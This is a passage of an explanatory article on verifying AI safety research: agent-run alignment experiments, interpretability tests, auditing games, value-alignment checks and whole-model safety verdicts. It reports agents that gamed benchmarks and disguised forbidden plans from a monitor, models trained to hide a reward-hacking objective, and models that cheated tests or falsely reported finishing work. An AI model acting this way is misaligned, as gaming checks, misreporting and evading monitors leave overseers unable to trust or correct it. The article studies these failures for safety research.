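Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety research. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers implemented the ideas, which covered seven of the failures, and tested them on the same benchmarks. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. On jailbreaks, the agents' best method closed 67 percent of the gap, and the best human idea closed 10 percent. On sycophancy, the agents' best method closed 26 percent and the best human idea closed 12 percent.

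The agents had an advantage because they could try a method, read its score and improve it, while the people submitted a written proposal and never saw a result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it somewhat. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but a researcher with a chance to revise might have fixed that.

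Anthropic's most striking comparison is even less fair. On deception, it compares 85 percent for the agents, an average of the best method from each of several runs, with 20 percent for the people, an average of six proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

The agents' low cost is the more useful result. A team of five agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, or at most 32 hours of agent time. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues see this as a reason to have people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

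Agents given a human idea as a starting point reached similar scores to agents given none, in 30 runs of each kind. All the agents began by reading a survey of human research, so this doesn't mean that human ideas were useless.

### Agents that tried to cheat

After the experience in April, the researchers used models to watch for cheating. Before each training run, a monitoring model checked the code for forbidden data or help from a larger model. After the run, other models read the agent's whole record, including its written reasoning, and flagged suspicious steps. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged record in full.

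They flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent). In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10, the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format. In 8, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some cases involved more than one of these.

Only one flagged method reached the top three in its ranking, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. The researchers reported none of the flagged methods as results.

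The true number of attempts may be higher, since these are only the ones the monitors caught. The monitoring depends on another oracle that also has false passes, and the same model both ran the agents and confirmed the cheating. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it found most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

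### Training a more capable model

In most of the August experiments, a strong model improved a much weaker one. AI companies may also want to use a current model to align its more capable successor. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of ability. The early version had received some initial training on good behavior, but not most of the alignment training that Anthropic gives its released models.

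Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. Its score came from a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The researchers rejected an attempt if it made any failure significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made the model more likely to recognize that it was being tested.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of data. The best set closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. That set contained only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. By comparison, Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, uses roughly 300,000 pairs of responses.

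This result suggests that a loop can improve a model at least as capable as the one doing the research. But it doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 optimized for the same audit that produced the 65 percent figure, and the researchers reported the best of its attempts. The full training also has to prevent problems that the audit doesn't measure, and Chen and colleagues note that the finding covers only these ten failures.

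The judge checks for test recognition by looking for signs of it in the audit conversations, so a model that recognized the test without showing it could still pass.

### Failures without a benchmark

Chen and colleagues explain their choice of problems by responding to Bowkis and colleagues, who warn that agents working on hard-to-supervise tasks will make systematic errors that human reviewers miss. With a benchmark, no reviewer has to decide whether each new method worked. Chen and colleagues called the benchmarks objective in the first version of their study and "pre-specified" in the revised version. The second term is more accurate because people still had to decide what to measure and whether each benchmark measured it.

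The researchers did this partly by hand. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the intended behavior. This check is sensible but limited, because even if all 25 labels are right, up to about 11 percent of the benchmark's labels could be wrong, at 95 percent confidence.

A benchmark also misses rare failures. The benchmarks in this study averaged about 200 test examples. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would have only a 2 percent chance of appearing in 200 examples, yet it would happen a hundred times a day in a service with a million daily conversations. Failures that first appear in a new model have no benchmark, so a loop has no score to improve.

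The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would last through further training. Developers often continue training a model on other tasks, such as programming.

Some failures may also take too long to measure. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only after an agent has worked on something for days. The teams in this study tried around 150 methods in a typical run, or about 30 per agent, because each method took about half an hour to train and not much longer to test. If each test took a full day, an agent with 48 hours could test two methods at most.

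## Interpretability: when is an explanation correct?

A benchmark reveals only the failures that its examples provoke. Interpretability researchers hope to find others by looking inside the model. They can record every number it computes, change any of them and run the model again. A full list of these numbers would be accurate, but nobody could learn anything from it. An explanation has to leave out nearly all of them, and researchers disagree about how much it can omit and still be correct.

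Many explanations are about a single neuron, a unit that combines numbers from earlier in the model into one number, its activation. When the activation is far from zero, the neuron fires, adding its own fixed pattern to the information passing through the model. A typical explanation might be that a neuron detects Portuguese.

### Predicting when a neuron fires

Someone who reads a correct description of a neuron should be able to predict when it fires. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested descriptions this way in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and described each neuron in plain language. A judge model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. Its predictions were right 95 percent of the time when the non-firing passages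 were random text.

Testing whether a description predicts a neuron's activity on random text is automatic and takes little compute, but a wrong description can easily pass. If a neuron detects Portuguese and most of the random text is in English, "Portuguese" and "Romance languages" predict its activity equally well. Passages in Spanish or French would show which description is right, but someone has to think of including them.

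An accuracy of 95 percent is also less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. If the neuron fires in one passage out of a hundred, and a judge is right about 95 percent of the passages where it fires and 95 percent of those where it doesn't, most of the judge's predictions that the neuron will fire will be wrong.

Tigges and colleagues also used two harder tests. In one, they switched a neuron off, which made the model worse at predicting text, and then filled in the activity that the judge expected from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. In the other, the judge wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That is difficult with a vague description, but success shows only that the description names one trigger for the neuron, and there may be others.

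### Changing the model to test an explanation

A component may respond to something in the input without much affecting the model's output. Researchers therefore test an explanation of a component by changing the component and checking whether the model's behavior changes as the explanation predicts. One common method is activation patching. Suppose a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and a researcher thinks a certain component carries the name. The researcher runs the model on the same sentence with "Anna" in place of "Mary", records the component's output, and inserts it into the original run. If the explanation is right, the model should become more likely to answer "Anna".

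An explanation can do well on prediction and badly on intervention. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI agents 20 concepts to look for in a language model, such as the Portuguese language or tax filings. The agents used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a mixture of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of 131,072. They had to choose the best feature for each concept.

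The researchers scored each choice in several ways. They checked how well the feature separated texts that expressed the concept from other texts, including near misses such as English writing about Portuguese. They also added the feature to the model's activity as it wrote, and had a judge model rate how strongly the concept appeared in the output. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 on separating texts, close to the 98.92 for features chosen by experts. The best agent scored only 31.47 on changing what the model wrote, compared with 57.75 for the experts' features.

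Intervention tests can also pass a wrong explanation. For example, removing a fuse silences a radio, which could wrongly suggest that the fuse makes the music. To control for accidental effects, Tan and colleagues also push the model equally hard in a random direction and count only the feature's additional effect. A feature could still score well for expressing the concept while garbling the rest of the text, so they rate the quality of the writing separately.

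Two explanations can also predict the same change. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that pushes the model toward the word "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who switched the neuron off only in questions about passwords might conclude that it stores a fact about hacking tools, and the experiment would seem to confirm this.

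*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several interpretability methods, including some that use interventions, produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. A random network has learned nothing, so any account of the concepts it has learned must be false. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance results. Researchers can check an interpretability method by trying it on a random network first, though a method that passes may still be wrong about a trained one.

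### How many neurons are understandable?

The share of a model's neurons that count as interpretable can depend on the test. In 2023, a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at Goodfire, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately.

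The models and tools have improved since 2023, but the new figure also depends on how successes are counted. A neuron that does one thing when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative counts as two successes. Including weaker activations tends to add related jobs. A neuron that fires on the Titanic also fires weakly on stories about other voyages. One tool listed several unrelated jobs for this neuron because it used only the preceding text, but the neuron was often firing where the next word was "boat". Whether "Titanic" and "boat comes next" are one job is partly a matter of taste. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the 90 percent figure as a rough indication.

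In a study Anthropic published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap judge each neuron by what it adds to the model's output. By this standard the "John" neuron has one function, although someone who looked only at what makes it fire would probably say it has two. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's optimism, but it can't confirm a figure for the share of neurons because it measures a share of cases.

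Another argument for studying neurons is that few of them matter at any moment. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the parts of the model they tested, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) looked for the same effect in 23 models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons.

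Larger models are therefore cleaner by the share of neurons kept but messier by the number. The number seems more important for tracing how a model chose a particular word. For the model that Goodfire tested, the share also depends on whether one counts a part that is always active, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting it raises the share from about 8 percent to about 18 percent.

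*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that other researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, since someone could know the main job of most neurons without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

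### Descriptions that rebuild the activity

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made the check part of the method. One copy of a language model translates a pattern of activity *h* from inside the original model into a few paragraphs of text. A second copy sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the pattern, producing *ĥ*. Training rewards both copies for making the reconstruction accurate. The score is

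1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average pattern. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. After training, the system reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A computer can calculate this score as easily as the loss in an attack, but a description can score well and still be false. When a passage mentioned a royal dynasty, a description might name a king who did not appear in it. Naming a king from the right dynasty probably still helps the reconstruction. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens are more often true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and trust details less.

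The researchers also tested some descriptions by changing the model's activity. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activity suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into patterns of activity. They then shifted the model's activity in the direction of the difference between the two patterns. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The failures don't prove that the description was wrong, because the plan may have had more influence at a different point in the model.

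Some descriptions concern what a model believes, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic especially wants to know when a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the descriptions mentioned such suspicions less often when a test was rewritten to be more realistic, and they did. Software testers would call this expected change a metamorphic relation. The result is some evidence that the descriptions are correct, but a method that merely reacted to artificial-sounding text would pass the same check.

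### Models with a known answer

Researchers can grade an explanation directly if they built the model to work in a known way. Tracr, released by researchers at Google DeepMind in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The program might compute what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Because researchers know every step of the program, they can check whether an interpretability method identifies the right components and correctly describes what each one does.

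Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that relies on this tidiness may succeed on them but fail on a real model. InterpBench, a collection of test networks from 2024, addressed this by training networks to carry out known computations, which made their weights more realistic. These networks were still small and performed simple tasks such as sorting a list, so explaining one correctly is weak evidence that the same method can explain why a chatbot lied.

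#### Planted behaviors

Full-sized models are too complicated to compile, but researchers can train them to have one known fault. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to misbehave in a particular way and hide it, and investigators who don't know the fault try to find it. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the model's hidden reward-hacking objective.

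People can't play the same game again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used AI agents as investigators, which also let them compare tools. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. The agent then made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any described the planted behavior.

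| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Behavior found |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text from many openings | No | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Choose the first words of the model's reply | No | 51.6% |
| Read summaries of Petri audits | No | 30.9% |
| Steer the model's activity toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The most successful agents never used tools that examine the models' internals. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group of models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing. Steering models toward honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, which led the agents to pursue false leads.

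These games are a good test of whether an investigator has found out what a model does. But an agent can win with no explanation of how the model does it, or with a wrong one. Because the rules allow ten guesses, an agent that knows what sort of faults researchers like to plant may also get one right without much investigation.

A tool may also work only because of how the researchers planted the behavior. Some of the models learned their behavior from 40,000 documents describing it. Having these models continue raw text revealed the behavior more than 80 percent of the time, perhaps because they reproduced something like those documents. Other models learned from example conversations and then received the strongest training against confessing. On these models, no tool beat chatting alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear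 whether tools that help in such games would also help with behaviors that arise naturally.

### Agents as interpretability researchers

The agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* designed their own experiments and could run as many as they liked, but they never saw their scores, so they did not work in a full research loop. They had to interpret their measurements themselves and often misread them. All 20 tasks used the same model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, so we can't infer from the results whether the agents would do as well on another model.

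*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that study circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task. An agent running Claude Opus 4.1 examined one component at a time. In each round, it read the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments, such as activation patching. A judge model then compared the agent's conclusions with human researchers' published explanations of six circuits.

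The agent matched the published explanations fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step. The published explanations were also an unreliable standard for grading. One described a component as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that correctly rejected this explanation would have scored lower. An agent could also match the published explanations without doing any research, since Opus 4.1 appeared to have memorized at least one of the findings and could guess others from superficial clues.

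*Agentic-imodels* (2026) automates work on a different kind of interpretability. A coding agent designs regression models, which predict a number from data, and people should be able to understand these models by reading them. The agent edits one file, runs two evaluations, records the results and repeats this until someone stops it. One evaluation is a set of interpretability tests. The instructions tell the agent not to write in the answers instead of building a real model, so the researchers evidently expected that a search might find this shortcut. Better models of this kind could replace some opaque ones, but they would not explain how an existing language model works.

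A loop that studied language models would need a score that stays valid when the loop optimizes for it. Sheshadri and colleagues improved their auditing tools using quick tests of whether a tool's output contained evidence of the planted behavior. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help an agent find the behavior. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents that had this clue kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A loop that optimized the quick test would have counted the tool as a success.

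Some interpretability questions can be checked automatically. A program can measure how well a description predicts a neuron's activity, or test whether switching the neuron off has the expected effect. With a judge model's help, it can also determine whether an investigator found a planted behavior. But no program can tell whether an explanation has left out something important, because that depends on inputs nobody has tried. An investigator who finds a hidden goal can often demonstrate it by provoking the behavior. But a search may find nothing because the investigator used the wrong tool, so it doesn't prove that a model has no hidden goals, just as failed attacks don't prove that no attack can succeed.

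### Is usefulness easier to check?

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

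Usefulness is easier to check than correctness when the task has a known answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. These results hold whether or not anyone has described the neurons correctly, and they show how interpretability compares with simpler methods, which a test of correctness alone would not.

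An explanation can be useful as a clue even if nobody knows whether it is right. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activity suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English while their replies were still in a foreign language. The search was a separate check, so a false description would only have wasted some of their time.

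Evidence is mixed on whether such clues help automated investigators. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent their descriptions and had it investigate the model from the 2025 auditing game. The agent found the cause of the model's misbehavior more often than agents without the descriptions did. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports no clear gains from a related tool that answers questions about a model's activations.

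Monitoring is harder to check because a monitor has to work on cases where nobody knows the answer. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Researchers can measure how often a monitor detects deception that they planted, but natural deception may look different inside the model. Lindsey wants such monitors because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A monitor is therefore most useful when a model's words and actions reveal nothing wrong, but in those cases researchers have little else to check its output against.

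## Value alignment and verdicts of safety

A monitor for deception has a definite target, even if nobody knows how often it misses. There is no agreed way to recognize a right answer to two other AI safety questions: what an AI model ought to value, and whether a particular model, taken as a whole, is safe to release. Companies still answer both whenever they train and release a model.

### Specifying and testing

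Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to read a teenager's private messages. A program can reword this request a hundred ways and count how often the chatbot helps. But the count means little until someone decides whether helping is wrong, and whether the answer changes if the child is nine or if the parent fears that an adult stranger is messaging the child.

People have to specify what counts as misalignment before they can test for it. In the ten-failures study, agents could reduce a model's sycophancy only because people had already decided that a model shouldn't give in to a user's mistaken belief. A failed test doesn't show whether the model behaved badly or the specification wrongly ruled out a reasonable answer. In Weyuker's account, a tester working from the wrong specification can find the mistake by asking the program's users what they need. This is harder when the question is about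 values, because users disagree.

Having an AI model write the specification doesn't remove the difficulty. A model can propose principles, apply them to unusual cases and revise them, but nobody has an independent standard for grading its proposals. If a second model grades them, someone has to trust the second model's values. People could give up on verification and trust a model as they trust a judge or a civil servant to apply vague rules sensibly. That seems reasonable if the model behaves predictably and people can correct its mistakes, but both conditions have to be tested, and people can correct a mistake only if they agree that it is one.

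### Checking values with a few questions

If someone can write the right values down, checking whether a machine shares them can be surprisingly easy. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a kind of driver's test for robots. They represent a person's values by a reward function R, which assigns a number to every situation *s*. Let V<sub>best</sub>(*s*) be the highest total reward that any robot could expect to earn starting from *s*, and V<sub>robot</sub>(*s*) the total that the robot under test would earn, both measured by the person's own R. The robot is aligned to within ε if

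V<sub>best</sub>(*s*) − V<sub>robot</sub>(*s*) ≤ ε for every *s*.

Wherever the robot starts, its choices never leave the person worse off by more than ε. When ε is zero, the robot is exactly aligned.

One example is a small grid in which a robot walks across an island. The robot gains 50 points for reaching the green goal, and loses 1 point for each white cell it crosses and 50 for each blue cell, which is water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the conditions below. The tester asks whether the robot prefers ending at the goal to crossing more white cells, and whether it prefers crossing white cells to crossing blue ones.

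So few questions suffice because the robot's own reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, here the colors of the cells. Suppose a robot prefers a route with four white cells to one with two white cells and a blue one. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, its weights must satisfy 4*w*<sub>white</sub> > 2*w*<sub>white</sub> + *w*<sub>blue</sub>, so *w*<sub>blue</sub> is less than 2*w*<sub>white</sub>. Each answer rules out some sets of weights. The test is complete when every remaining set would lead to behavior the person considers best. A rational robot always does what its weights favor, so the tester doesn't have to watch it in every cell.

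Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can verify a rational robot's value alignment in infinitely many environments, if the environments share the same situations and reward function. Each query reveals the robot's entire policy (its rule for choosing actions) in an environment the tester built for the purpose, so two queries yield far more information than two ordinary questions.

They also tried the approach in a driving simulation, where a program built the test from a person's preferences between routes, without access to the reward function behind them. When a simulated person supplied the preferences, the best tests were always right, and one of them had only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72 percent accurate.

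All these tests require a rational robot, and most require features that the person and the robot share. The exact tests also require a known reward function. Brown and colleagues defend the assumption of shared features by pointing out that a neural network can learn complicated features and robots can ask about ones they lack. Rationality is harder to assume for a language model, which may answer a question and its paraphrase differently. Its answers to six questions may then reveal little about how it would answer a seventh. The tester also has to assume that the robot acts on its stated preferences, since a robot that gave the right answers and then behaved differently would pass.

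Observing actions instead of asking about preferences can't establish exact alignment either. Brown and colleagues point out that a robot that chooses well in a situation might choose differently the next time.

The assumption about the reward function is the most restrictive for value alignment. Few people could write one down. A program can estimate one person's from their preferences, as in the driving simulation, but a group may not have one. Suppose three people rank three outcomes, the first as A, B, C; the second as B, C, A; and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. Writing a driver's test for this group would first require some other way to settle the disagreement, and a different method might produce a different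 test.

### Is a certificate of alignment possible?

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that nobody can certify alignment over open-ended inputs, even with a formal definition of alignment. An ideal check would be sound and complete, as defined earlier, and tractable, meaning its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. Agarwal argues that a check can have any two of these properties but not all three.

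Part of the argument is that deciding whether a neural network has some property on every possible input is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no check can always do it in polynomial time. For systems that can run any program, the task is impossible by Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given nontrivial property. Agarwal acknowledges that this stronger result doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have limited context windows and finite precision.

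Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of test inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same outputs. A check based only on those outputs must give both systems the same verdict, so it either accepts the misaligned system, which makes it unsound, or rejects the aligned one, which makes it incomplete.

The paper illustrates this with a system that takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if *x* exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between those two values. If no test input falls between them, the tester can't tell the systems apart.

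However, a tester who knows the standard can try *x* = 0.05. An output of 1 proves that θ is below 0.05, and an output of 0 proves that it is at least 0.05. A check that uses only this input is sound and rejects only one aligned system, the one with θ = 0.05. Agarwal proves that a sound check with *n* tests must wrongly reject aligned systems over an interval of length at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)), but the proof depends on setting the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the tester has chosen the inputs.

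One test is enough here because the tester knows that the output changes only once, from 0 to 1, as *x* increases. Brown and colleagues rely on similar knowledge when they infer a robot's behavior everywhere from a few weights. Agarwal's assumption rules out such knowledge, so the two results don't conflict. They rest on different assumptions about how much a system's behavior on some inputs reveals about its behavior on others. Language models fall somewhere in between. A model that refuses a request usually refuses similar ones, but jailbreaks are exceptions, and nobody can reliably predict them.

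The argument about information also applies only to checks that work by trying inputs, and a program can read a model's weights too. The robustness certificates for image classifiers described earlier cover infinitely many pictures without testing each one, and anyone who could read θ in Agarwal's example would know the answer immediately. The argument about computation still applies to checks that read weights, but it concerns the worst case. A particular model may still be quick to check, especially if its developers designed it to be easy to verify.

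Agarwal also tried to certify that a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units gave a high enough output throughout a square region. A fast, sound method succeeded for up to 49 percent of the region but was inconclusive for 64 percent or more. This result illustrates the method's limits better than it does the theorem, since a slower exact method could probably settle the question for such a small network.

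The practical conclusion still holds despite these objections. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>5000</sup> inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is a finite number but too large for any set of tests to cover a meaningful share. Agarwal therefore recommends that anyone who makes a safety claim state which of the three properties they have given up, which inputs the claim covers and what it leaves out. Even a perfect certificate would depend on a formal definition of alignment, so it could not settle what a model ought to value.

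### Judging a whole model

Without a certificate, people who release a model have to judge its safety from incomplete evidence. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgment an overall safety assessment and define it as an estimate of the probability that a model is not scheming. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence about the next, while people gradually hand over more of the research to the agents.

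This plan could fail because agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next generation. Bowkis and colleagues set both dangers aside and consider a third, that the research looks convincing but contains errors nobody notices. A company could then release a dangerous model, believing it was safe.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors because some of the work is both fuzzy and hard to supervise. A task is fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria of success, but it can still be easy for people to judge. Nearly everyone can recognize a bus in a photograph, for example, even though hardly anyone could write a precise rule for doing so. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if people's judgments about it are systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the ether, despite having little evidence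 for it, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. But if a wrong judgment about alignment leads to a catastrophic release, the correction will come too late.

One such task is deciding how much we can infer from a proxy, such as what a model's honesty in an evaluation implies about a more capable model with real opportunities to cause harm. Tasks that seem well defined can require similar judgments. For example, an agent that looks for weaknesses in a model has to decide which behaviors to provoke, what situation to create, how to interpret the response and which results to report.

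#### Errors that reviewers miss

Human researchers make errors of this kind too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that AI agents' errors will be harder to spot.

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. The errors that remain will therefore tend to be those that people don't notice.
- Agents make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
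- Agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and a safety assessment may draw on too many studies for anyone to see how they depend on one another.
- The solution for a highly capable AI may involve concepts or arguments that people can't follow at all.

The damage could spread if agents also invent the measures that other agents optimize. People devised "performance gap recovered", the score in the weak-to-strong experiment, and could examine its flaws. If an agent devised a measure with a subtle flaw, the flaw would affect every later study that used the measure.

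Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29 percent of samples. But testers caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Their argument is weakest where they move from these errors to ones that future reviewers will miss. The five reasons make it plausible that reviewers will miss errors, but they don't establish how often this will happen or whether agents will do worse than people overall.

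They may also go too far in saying that alignment lacks the safe feedback that corrects mistakes in other fields, since less serious failures do provide feedback. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a recent wave of misalignment incidents, after which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But a model that hid its goals until it could do serious damage might produce no such warning.

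### Five tests with the same flaw

A safety assessment can also be wrong even if every study it relies on is correct. Suppose five tests each pass an unsafe model 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, an unsafe model has about a 0.03 percent chance (0.2<sup>5</sup>) of passing all five. But if one unsafe model in ten has a trait that defeats every test, such as the ability to recognize when it is being tested, at least 10 percent of unsafe models will pass all five, more than 300 times as many. Each test can still have a false-pass rate of 20 percent, so measuring the tests one at a time would not reveal this shared weakness.

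Suppose one in ten of the models that a company might build is unsafe, and safe models always pass. After a model passes one test, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 10 percent to about 2.2 percent. If it passes five independent tests, the chance is about 1 in 28,000. If the five tests share the flaw, the chance is still about 1.1 percent, half of what it was after one test. A hundred more tests with the same flaw would hardly reduce it further.

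Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that a model isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same wrong theory of how AI models behave, they may all be wrong. The papers may also share a method, an AI author or reviewers with the same biases. Some of these connections are hard to see.

Checking every pair of tests for shared errors isn't enough to show that the whole set errs independently. For example, three tests might each miss half of all unsafe models, with the first two erring independently and the third missing a model whenever the first two both catch it or both miss it. Any two of these tests look independent, but all three miss the same model one time in four, rather than the one time in eight expected if all three were independent.

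Tests that fail for different reasons are therefore more useful than additional tests of the same kind. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks as a possible aid. Engineers use these diagrams to record how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but they can only draw the dependences they know about. If someone could devise a single decisive experiment, it would avoid this problem. An agent could also choose the few most important papers for people to combine, but then the verdict would depend on the agent's choice.

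### A verdict on Anthropic's models

AI companies already publish assessments of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment into a series of claims. Two of these are that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that severe, unknown misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. Another is that the threat modeling is sufficient, which roughly means that Anthropic has considered the dangers that matter. A test can refute that claim by revealing a new danger, but no test can confirm it.

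Four arguments support the claim that severe, unknown misalignment is very unlikely. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. Anthropic takes each argument alone to show only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether the four combined justify "very unlikely" depends on how likely they are to fail together. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which could undermine both the tests of current models and the favorable experience with earlier ones.

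Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, the previous rating was "very low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

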